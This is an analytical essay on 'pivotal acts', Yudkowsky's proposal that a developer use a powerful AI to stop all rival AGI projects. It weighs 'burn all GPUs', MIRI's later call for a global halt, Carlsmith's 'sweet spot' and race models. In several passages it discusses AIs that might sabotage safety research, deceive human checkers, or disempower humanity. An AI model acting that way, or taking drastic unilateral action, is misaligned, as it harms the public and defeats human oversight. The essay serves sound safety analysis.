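# Pivotal acts and the risk a developer may take to prevent an AI catastrophe

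## What a pivotal act is and why it was proposed

A pivotal act is an action, usually taken with a powerful AI system, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Typically, it prevents anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He and his colleagues argued that whoever first builds a powerful AI system with enough care should use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The claim is controversial because a system powerful enough to do this could also kill a great many people if it goes wrong. A developer who follows the argument takes that risk on everyone's behalf to remove one it believes is larger.

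Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it is powerful enough to do great harm. The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents this.

Ending that period is a more modest aim than securing a good future. MIRI (2017) argued that humanity first needs a long stretch of stability to work out what future it wants, and that people will make irreversible choices badly under the threat of extinction. On this view, the pivotal act only provides that time, and people can solve the full alignment problem afterwards.

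### The definition and its guard

Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. The Arbital article *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which excludes actions whose effects fade before then.

The page also calls the term "guarded", meaning that its users should refuse to stretch it, because a researcher whose project matters less than he hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant by some indirect route. Arbital's non-example is an AI so restricted that it can only produce machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. The day after this AI starts work, the world is in as much danger as before. Someone could argue that it helps alignment research by advancing mathematics, but mathematics has many other inputs.

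Arbital's contrasting example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but the outcome would depend on different things, because they would get about 27 years of thinking time for each day that passes outside instead of having to race at the same speed as everyone else.

A deck of cards illustrates the threshold for calling an act pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, AI systems far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good one and a black ace is a fatal one. Someone deals until an ace turns up or some other card stops the deal. Most cards are like a better chess program, and the dealing continues after them. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal. Neither is a card that raises the probability of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although this would be highly desirable,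 according to Arbital. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues.

Arbital doesn't specify how large an increase in the probability of survival, between one percentage point and eighty, makes an act pivotal. It restricts the term to keep attention on the few acts that would greatly change the outcome. Smaller improvements can still be valuable, since raising the chance that eight billion people survive by one percentage point saves eighty million lives in expectation.

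Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that settled the future, including an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers repeatedly found that they had no short name for the good events alone. For instance, asking how hard the easiest pivotal act would be gave a useless answer if the term included destroying the world, which is presumably much easier than saving it. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant only the good events, "existential catastrophe" the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" both.

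Under the changed definition, an act is pivotal only if it succeeds. A developer about to deploy a risky system can therefore only attempt a pivotal act, because it cannot know beforehand whether the attempt will succeed. Calling the plan a pivotal act assumes that it will, which is the point in dispute.

People have often used the term more loosely than its definition allows. Raemon (2022) complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people had picked up the term from context, mostly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that a delay can qualify if a second plan uses the time to achieve lasting safety. In the commenter's example, if the second plan works provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then an act that secures those six years is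 enough. Without a second plan, the risk returns when the delay ends.

### The argument in steps

The fullest statement of the case for a pivotal act is by Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. An AGI that people build with anything like present methods could kill everyone.
2. Less careful developers will soon follow the first careful one, and one of them will build the AGI that does.
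3. People cannot stop those followers by ordinary means, and an AI too weak to be dangerous cannot stop them either.
4. So the first developer must use its own AGI to stop the rest, while few others have one.

Yudkowsky bases the first premise on what he calls the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failure, and they can do so with weak AI systems, but when a system capable of killing everybody fails, nobody is left to apply the lesson. He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

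Estimates of how likely the disaster is rest on judgement and differ widely. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with today's understanding. Its president, Nate Soares, puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20%, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats without a time frame. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, spoke of something like a coin flip, but for an AI takeover rather than extinction, and only if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The estimates are for different events under different conditions, so averaging them would be a mistake, but even the lowest is high enough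 that the first premise deserves to be taken seriously.

The second premise is that the leading developers would have little time before others could also build an AGI capable of destroying the world. In a conversation with Ngo that MIRI published in 2021, Yudkowsky estimated three months to two years, in a best case where many other social difficulties had already gone away. In *AGI Ruin* he expected five other actors to have the power to destroy the world two years after the first one had it. His reasons are that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Neither figure is based on a measurement. Yudkowsky compares a safe AGI that does little to a sponge, which is also safe. If the premise is right, a developer that builds such a system leaves the world in as much danger as before.

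The third premise rules out what he calls a pivotal weak act, one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. If people could work out how to stop every rival, they could do it now, without waiting for AGI. If they need an AI because it can find methods they can't, that same ability makes it dangerous. This is a general argument, not a proof, but it is supported by the fact that people have looked for a weak act and found none.

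Richard Ngo, the other participant in the 2021 conversation, questioned this. He suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can, and thought that a system might understand the world far better than humans while being much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that both are more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. Ngo said this point could change his mind about the larger question. If Ngo is right, developers might get decisive help from a system well short of the one Yudkowsky describes, and could avoid much more of the risk.

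If the premises are true, humanity survives only if somebody stops the followers, but it does not follow that a particular company may go ahead, given its system and the chance of disaster.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips developers use to train and run AI systems. In the version he gave Ngo, an AGI builds self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU in the world and do nothing else.

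He says in both the conversation with Ngo and *AGI Ruin* that he does not advocate this act. He has two reasons for choosing an example he can disown. First, the tiny machines would have to find chips in a complicated open environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. Second, every sufficiently powerful act that he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make and still be taken seriously. He told Ngo that he had a different, more alignable act in mind, also outside the window, but he did not name it.

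The example is meant to set a level of power, which Yudkowsky calls a mild overestimate of what it would take to keep others from destroying the world within six months or three years. When someone proposes an alignment method, he asks whether it would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail this test because the system they describe is too weak to do anything on that scale, or because a system powerful enough would no longer be easy to align.

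For somebody judging a real proposal, the device has a cost. Readers can argue about how strong the AI must be. They cannot check whether the act Yudkowsky would in fact choose would work, or whom it would hurt. Arbital is hardly more specific: its list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences by means that cause only "acceptable" collateral damage, and it gives no figure for acceptable. (Yudkowsky did give one in *AGI Ruin*, where he said he would take a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.)

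### Who held the view, and what MIRI recommends now

MIRI set out the institutional version in 2017, working backwards from a good future. It thought the most likely way to end the acute risk period was for a project to use AGI for a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI wanted the project to put every possible effort into alignment and to build a "minimal aligned AGI", one with no more capability than the tasks require, because capability makes alignment harder. Readers soon misread the phrase as permission to do minimal alignment work.

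MIRI also said that the project would need strong security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead over competitors to spend time on safety. It did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions, and it endorsed no particular developer even when it was most hopeful about this route. It later explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the list described how things might go well, not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself.

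Andrew Critch is the best known of those who rejected the idea. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he reported that a number of people around the effective altruism and rationalist communities argued, some jokingly and some seriously, for a team that would forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. He thought the arguments were flawed and the intention itself was harmful to any institution that held it, and added that the successful AI labs did not seem to hold it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed instead a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each do a part.

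A commenter on Raemon's post objected to the concept of a pivotal act, arguing that people make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence rather than one strong intervention, and that the search for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. A defender replied that AGI is a new kind of event, that no smooth process leads to safety unless somebody deliberately takes major steps, and that people can't use general lessons about complex systems to recognise an exception. The critic had claimed only that most safety comes from elsewhere, not that heroic acts never work. Raemon commented that many plans sound helpful but would not be enough, even together, to leave the acute risk period, which seems to me the point worth keeping from the exchange.

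MIRI has since changed its recommendation. It said in its 2024 strategy update that until recently it had placed much more hope in solutions to the spread of AGI that relied on alignment, because the obstacles to an international ban were so obvious. It then became less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, while governments and the public proved more receptive than it had expected. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

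MIRI's position has hardened since. Its 2024 communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from MIRI staff, found an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm in every path it considered except the one with an off switch and a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). By June 2026, MIRI was calling in the press for the US government to lead a global halt (*Announcing*, 2026).

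MIRI's goal of ending the danger is the same as in 2017, but its view of who should do it has changed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the leading actors only delays the deadline, but he mentioned one exception in passing, a complete halt to both hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. MIRI is now trying to bring about that halt. A developer who invokes the pivotal-act argument today therefore cannot appeal to the authority of MIRI, the organisation that did most to develop it.

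### What a judge of such a claim has to ask

A developer may argue that it should deploy a dangerous system because others will do worse if it doesn't. The questions below are ordered by how much work a bad answer would save, starting with the most, because there is no need for further calculation if the act would not end the danger.

1. Would the act really end the danger, and for how long?
2. What would happen if the developer held back?
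3. Given those two answers, what is the highest probability of mass death at which deploying would still reduce the total danger?
4. How does that probability compare with the limits that regulators set for other dangerous technologies?
5. What do AI companies' own policies allow when a rival is less careful?
6. How far should one correct the developer's estimates, given that the developer made them and wants to proceed?
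7. Does a developer have the right to impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it, even if its numbers are right?
8. How would rivals and governments react once they learned of the plan, and could they achieve the same end jointly?
9. When, if ever, do the answers together justify going ahead?

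## Checking whether the act would end the danger

A developer that claims deploying its system would prevent a catastrophe has to explain what the system would do and how long this would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. It also has to explain what people would do with that time, because a delay helps only if someone uses it to make the world safe in the long term.

### The argument that no weak act exists

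Yudkowsky thinks an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop anybody, and he calls this the safe-but-useless trade-off. People often suggest that developers could confine their AIs to some harmless job. His standard reply in *AGI Ruin* is that either the job takes thinking that is itself dangerous, or the job is harmless and does not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. One of his examples is an AI that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thought would be "cool" but would stop nobody.

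His conclusion that there are no pivotal weak acts depends on four claims:

- People can't stop every rival with the means they have now, because the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would stop them.
- An AI that can stop the rivals must therefore find and carry out plans that people could not.
- That ability won't stay confined to the task for which the developer wants it.
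- Developers can't instil it through millions of cheap, safe practice runs, because nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs.

If all four are true, the developer has to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it not to. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safeguards keep working.

The claim about existing means looks weaker now than it did in 2022. A reviewer who reassessed all 43 points of *AGI Ruin* in spring 2026 agreed with most of them, but thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong that people can't just decide not to build AGI. The computing needed to train a leading model has grown exponentially since the essay came out, and building and running such models takes the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. The reviewer thought that governments could hold development back for more than two years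 if they were serious about it, even while algorithms improved. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had denied only that restraint could last, since somebody in a small country with enough chips would eventually build AGI. Both may be right, because governments might be able to prevent AGI for a few years, but in Yudkowsky's view this would only postpone the danger.

Even a delay would need political agreement. Yudkowsky asks why people can't do the job today if a weak AI would be enough. That is a good question if the obstacle is an unsolved engineering problem. But if officials doubt the danger, or can't check whether other states are keeping their promises, a weak AI could help by producing evidence or inspection tools, without the power to overcome anybody. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought ordinary policy influence was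 much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive. He also thought it would be difficult, because it requires a kind of cooperation that states have often failed to achieve even when the stakes were clear.

Yudkowsky illustrates the claim that abilities spread by saying that nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones. The 2026 reviewer answered that AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and that these skills improve much faster than others. A developer might therefore make a system very good at catching other models that cheat on their tests without making it as good at manipulating people.

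Several commenters disagreed. One argued that specialised training takes a model only slightly beyond the general frontier, and that the large gains come from making models better at everything. The same commenter said companies were investing in the wrong skills for safety, since software engineering is profitable and easy to grade but also speeds up AI development, while models remained poor at the conceptual work that alignment seems to need. Another thought automated safety research already had stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Nobody had figures for how far training in one skill carries over to others, so this claim remains unresolved.

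Christiano had already disputed the claim about practice runs. He expected AIs to do impressive projects by training on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combining those abilities in large collaborations that would at first include many people. The reviewer judged that this described how companies were training models in 2026 very well. Nothing that has happened so far resembles Yudkowsky's picture of a system that designs molecular machines in one leap. But nobody has tried to combine small skills to do something as large as stopping every rival.

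### Whether usefulness comes before danger

All these replies depend on AI becoming useful enough before it becomes too dangerous. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that order, because AI could improve smoothly and still gain the power to kill everyone before it becomes useful enough. Anyone who expects the useful abilities to come first should therefore name a useful task that a system could do while it is still safe.

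The usual candidate is alignment research that people can check, which Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than generating it in almost every field of research and development. He expects AIs to propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can, he expects them to speed up alignment greatly. He concedes that this does not solve the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, there is no guarantee that AIs will.

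In a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one commenter proposed having a confined AI write a textbook on alignment, equal to twenty years' work by ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao. Experts would check the book, and the developers would reset the AI, have it write the book again with no memory of the earlier versions, and compare the results. The commenter reasoned that an AI improving evenly at everything would beat people at mathematics long before it beat them at deception, because humans evolved to resist deception but not to do proofs.

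There are two serious objections to this. The first is that an aligned AI doesn't stay aligned if others can hack it, so whoever writes a good textbook has to anticipate attacks at a superhuman level, and can probably also deceive its readers. The commenter thought security was the easier part and that a second textbook could supply it. The second objection is that most of the work in alignment is working out what to prove, so experts can check a proof and still miss that the theorem is about the wrong thing.

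The 2026 reviewer reported that AI models were already much better than the reviewer at security research and could test dozens of cases overnight. But as of about April 2026, the reviewer could have understood basically everything they did, given an explanation. This is encouraging about models of that date, but it is weak evidence about a later system that tries to hide a flaw. As a commenter pointed out, the danger could stay near zero for several releases and then rise steeply, even if each release were only a little more capable than the last.

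### Carlsmith's "sweet spot"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), gives the most developed account of the middle ground between a useless AI and an uncontrollable one. He starts from three "security factors": how well people can make new AI systems safe, judge the risk, and hold development back when needed. AI labour can strengthen all three, for example by doing alignment research, forecasting risks or designing ways to verify agreements.

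Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AIs speed up the development of still better AIs. In the other, people use safe AIs to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AIs. His strategy works if the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capabilities loop.

He calls the place to do this the sweet spot, where AIs are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. The plan is to reach this zone, stay there as long as possible, and get as much safety work out of the AIs as one can.

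Because Carlsmith allows for countermeasures, his system can be fairly strong as long as the defences around it are stronger, whereas Yudkowsky looked for a system that is safe because it is weak. Better defences widen the zone in which Carlsmith's system is safe. Beyond that is a "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. A system able to burn every GPU would be in the spicy zone or beyond it.

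Carlsmith isn't sure the sweet spot exists. By the time AIs can help enough, they may already be able to take over. Even if it does exist, developers may pass through it too quickly for it to matter, or fail to get useful work out of the AIs. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and an AI that wants power could sabotage safety research while doing its other work well. The skills that speed up AI development may also arrive long before the ones that help with safety. He still thinks giving up on AI labour now would be extremely foolish, because it is likely to become the main source of progress in every other field.

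He is also suspicious of strategies in which developers race to the brink of catastrophe and promise to stop at the last moment. By then the race is hard to stop, and nobody can be confident that anyone will do so in time.

Carlsmith's simple model has one line for how capable an actor's AI is and another for how capable it could safely be. One commenter objected that every developer has its own pair of lines, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged this elsewhere and had kept the model simple on purpose. But a developer arguing for a pivotal act can't leave the other developers out. A careful developer that spends two years in the sweet spot has not stopped any of them. It also needs them to hold back, or it needs to produce something in those two years that the less careful ones will use.

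### Defending the world without stopping the rivals

If people could make the world robust enough, a rival's dangerous AI would do limited harm and nobody would have to stop the rival from building it. According to Carlsmith, AIs could help by securing software, watching for rogue AIs, blocking attempts at manipulation, and speeding up disease detection and vaccines. Christiano adds that aligned AIs could use up the "free energy", meaning the unclaimed opportunities that a rogue AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

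A defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and considers whether aligned AI at "takeover level" could reverse the attacker's advantage. If it could, the world might depend less on a global pause. But a defender at that level could itself take over, so its developer would have to align it first, which is the task a weak act was supposed to avoid. Defences that weaker systems can build avoid this problem, but whether they would be enough depends on how strong the attacker is and how suddenly it appears.

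Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, expects a far more powerful kind of AI to appear very suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that the human brain shows such a core is possible. When somebody finds it, he expects the new kind of AI, which would also need far less computing power, to emerge in one place while the world is not ready for it.

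Defending the world against out-of-control AGIs would then take a great deal of work in advance. Defenders would have to secure the important systems against an opponent nobody had seen, because they could not practise on slightly weaker attackers and repair the holes one by one. They also could not find it by counting large data centres. Today's AIs could help with some of this work, such as checking software for flaws, but only if people act on the results before the new kind of AI arrives.

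Christiano finds such a sudden jump very unlikely. He says that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, other AIs will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. Pivotal acts make the most sense in Byrnes's scenario, where one project may have AGI while no other is close. But in that scenario the developer also has the least experience with its system and the least time to test it.

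If Christiano is right about gradual progress, a decisive event may be unnecessary. He calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because better alignment research, convincing demonstrations of the danger and stronger defences can reduce the risk without any one of them being pivotal. Carlsmith speaks of a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". The 2026 reviewer similarly objected that using the example of burning all GPUs as a yardstick makes people overestimate how strong an AI needs to be, because persuading governments to pause, or building an AI that can align its successor, takes different skills.

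Yudkowsky thinks such contributions are woefully insufficient, and it is fair to ask their supporters how much they add up to. But they do little to justify a developer taking a large risk. If safety comes from a thousand small contributions, most of them don't require that developer's dangerous system, so the developer has to show what deploying it would add.

### "Burn all GPUs" as a test case

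Yudkowsky disowns this act, but it is still a good test case because it is specific enough that we can ask what would happen next if it worked exactly as intended.

AI can run on chips other than GPUs. Google trains its models on processors of its own design, and ordinary processors can do the same calculations more slowly. If an act destroyed only GPUs, developers would continue the race on other hardware. Destroying that hardware too would mean destroying much of the world's ordinary computing. Even then, if Byrnes is right about how little computing a future AI will need, what remained could still be enough.

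Then there is rebuilding. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, that the factories survive and keep expanding as planned, and that algorithms don't improve. Next year's output is then as large as everything installed today, so the world has its present stock back after twelve months. The delay to a rival depends on how much computing it needs:

| Computing the rivals need | Without the act | After the act | Delay |
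|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the present stock | 12 months | 19 months | 7 months |
| Four times | 24 months | 28 months | 4 months |
| Eight times | 36 months | 38 months | 2 months |

(If the present stock is 1, the stock after t years is 2^t without the act and 2^t − 1 with it. Setting each equal to the amount needed gives the times.)

The delay shrinks because the act destroys only existing chips, and a growing industry soon makes many times that number. Real factories would not keep producing as planned afterwards, so the true delay would probably be longer. But burning the chips once would have to disrupt the industry badly to cause a delay of even three years.

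The developer could prevent rebuilding by having the machines stay active and melt every new chip. The effect would then last as long as the machines kept working, but this would no longer be a single act. People would live under a permanent enforcement system that they depended on never to malfunction, and somebody would have to control it. If the AGI runs on GPUs, it would also have to spare its own to be able to respond when people start to rebuild. Its developer would then have the most valuable computers on Earth, and every government would have a reason to take them.

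The economic damage would be severe, because GPUs are also used in medical imaging, weather forecasting, engineering and many ordinary computers. Losing them would slow the rebuilding and so lengthen the delay, but people would also die as a result, and any assessment of the act should include those deaths. The delay would give alignment researchers more time, but they study AI systems by running them and would have lost the equipment they need to do that.

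Finally, the developer's staff are subject to the police and army of the country they live in. If the act takes weeks, officials may arrest the team before it is finished. Even if it succeeds at once, they may arrest the team afterwards and seize the AGI, which would then be controlled by people who had no part in the plan and may not be careful. To rule this out, the developer would need the power to resist states. Christiano points out that such power would let a company dictate a new world order, and that states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, apart from anything rivals might do in return. So even an apparently limited act like melting some chips requires something close to a takeover if its effects are to last.

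### How much time the act would buy

Even an act that permanently stops every rival might not give people the time they need. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* supposes that a project has produced smarter humans, and that a limited AI then removes all the time pressure that competing projects create. The project still faces "internal time pressure", because its members have to decide what goal to give a more powerful successor, and they may have to decide before anybody understands the options well enough.

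The post's author later gave an example with very generous assumptions. The UN Security Council authorises one man to launch an AI that permanently shuts down all other projects. The AI's designers are guaranteed to hit whatever goal they aim at, and a global electorate picks the goal. Nearly all the options would turn out well, but one has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If that one wins, humanity dies out over a few dozen generations, so gently that no one objects. The example assumes that the electorate has to hurry, so it isn't evidence of how likely such pressure is, but it does show why a developer's plan has to cover what happens inside the project after its rivals are gone.

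Some people propose gaining much more time without a pivotal act. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan is to slow research, make AI companies disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries. Governments and companies may refuse, and a comparison with a pivotal act has to include that chance. But if they agreed, the world would gain about fourteen years without having to trust anyone's AGI first. A developer whose act would gain only a few months has to explain what people could finish in those months, and why there is no safer way to get the time.

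## Estimating what would happen if the developer held back

A developer that wants to deploy a dangerous system usually argues that something worse will happen if it doesn't. The background risk, written b, is the probability of catastrophe if the developer holds back. If b is close to zero, a pivotal act has almost nothing to prevent, so the case for deploying depends on showing that b is high.

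A developer that holds back can still do safety research, sell weaker systems, lobby for a treaty or warn its government. It should therefore estimate b for the best of these alternatives rather than for shutting down.

### "Someone worse will do it"

This short argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Another developer can build such a system.** The evidence would be a particular company or state with enough chips, staff and research.
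- **It will do so soon.** A rival three years behind leaves time to try other things, while a rival six months behind leaves very little.
- **It will be less careful.** People may dislike a rival for its politics or its owner, but b depends on how likely its system is to kill people.
- **Nobody can stop it in another way,** such as by law, export controls or an agreement.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival builds such a system, a 70% chance that nobody then stops it from being used, and a 50% chance that using it causes human extinction. Then b is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. Someone who puts the same chances at 50%, 50% and 30% gets 7.5%. None of these guesses looks absurd on its own, but the results differ by a factor of almost four.

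The developer should take the most care in estimating the last number in each product. If a rival's system would kill everyone because nobody knows how to align such systems, the developer's own system might do so for the same reason. A developer that estimates a 50% chance of disaster from its rival's system and 5% from its own has to point to something it does differently, such as a test that the rival skips.

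The evidence on whether rivals could be stopped by other means is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would show that governments are willing to act, but a company can use a system internally without releasing it. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of American national security practitioners, in which 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was already at or above the highest level they would accept to keep American leadership. But one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

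Every leading developer can also make the same argument about the others. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, worried that a company may hesitate to slow down because a rival could continue. If two companies each deploy because they fear the other, much of the background risk that each cites comes from the other's use of the argument.

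### How the developer's own progress changes the answer

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description, partly because racing makes it more likely that the opponent will race too. A government that sees no rival close to AGI may have little reason to start a crash programme.

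A developer can also help its rivals directly. Its success shows them which methods work, its staff take what they know to other companies, and a thief may copy the model. Its lead may also make rivals less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to make more unsafe choices. But the race was short and artificial, unsafe choices put only the player's own interests at risk, and the effect came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered.

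Suppose the background risk b is 10% if the developer stays out of the race, but 25% if it races for three years and then holds back. After three years, the developer would be right to use 25% in its calculation, because the danger is real whoever created it. But the developer added 15 percentage points of that risk itself, and it should have counted them three years earlier, when it was deciding whether to race.

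Racing also makes b harder to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, and that fear of falling behind a rival could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Outsiders would then have the least information about rivals when claims about them mattered most.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how competing teams would trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

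A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at which point

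s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level, s, to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

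The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 2, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
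| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that development is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

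*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model by Fudenberg and Koh that reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. Two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The models probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, whereas two firms that want to slow down together each have to see that the other is slowing down. In the later model, a high risk also rules out perpetual racing. So a developer who says that the danger is very high and that its rivals will race regardless has to explain why those rivals don't respond to the danger. For example, they may not believe in it.

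The older model gives little support to the argument that "someone worse will do it". If one of five teams leaves the race, with no information and enmity at 1 (each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster), the risk falls from 60% to 50%. This result follows from the assumption that the teams are alike. A developer that was more careful than the others could raise the risk by leaving, but it would have to show that it was more careful. Reducing enmity has a larger effect. If all five teams stay but think a rival's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, the risk falls from 60% to 20%. Developers may therefore make a disaster more likely by repeatedly telling each other that the wrong winner would be a catastrophe.

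These percentages come from a model too simplified to give forecasts. It assumes that the first AI settles the race, that no government can intervene, and that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. Yudkowsky would reject the last assumption, since he thinks nobody knows how to build a safe AGI at any speed.

### What people say the probability is

The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The group asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question in full. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, 1,321 of whom answered this version of the question.

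AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

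The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a narrower event, in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control.

Individuals have given figures too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate, not the company's, in September 2026. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote about the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes other estimates, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

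| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
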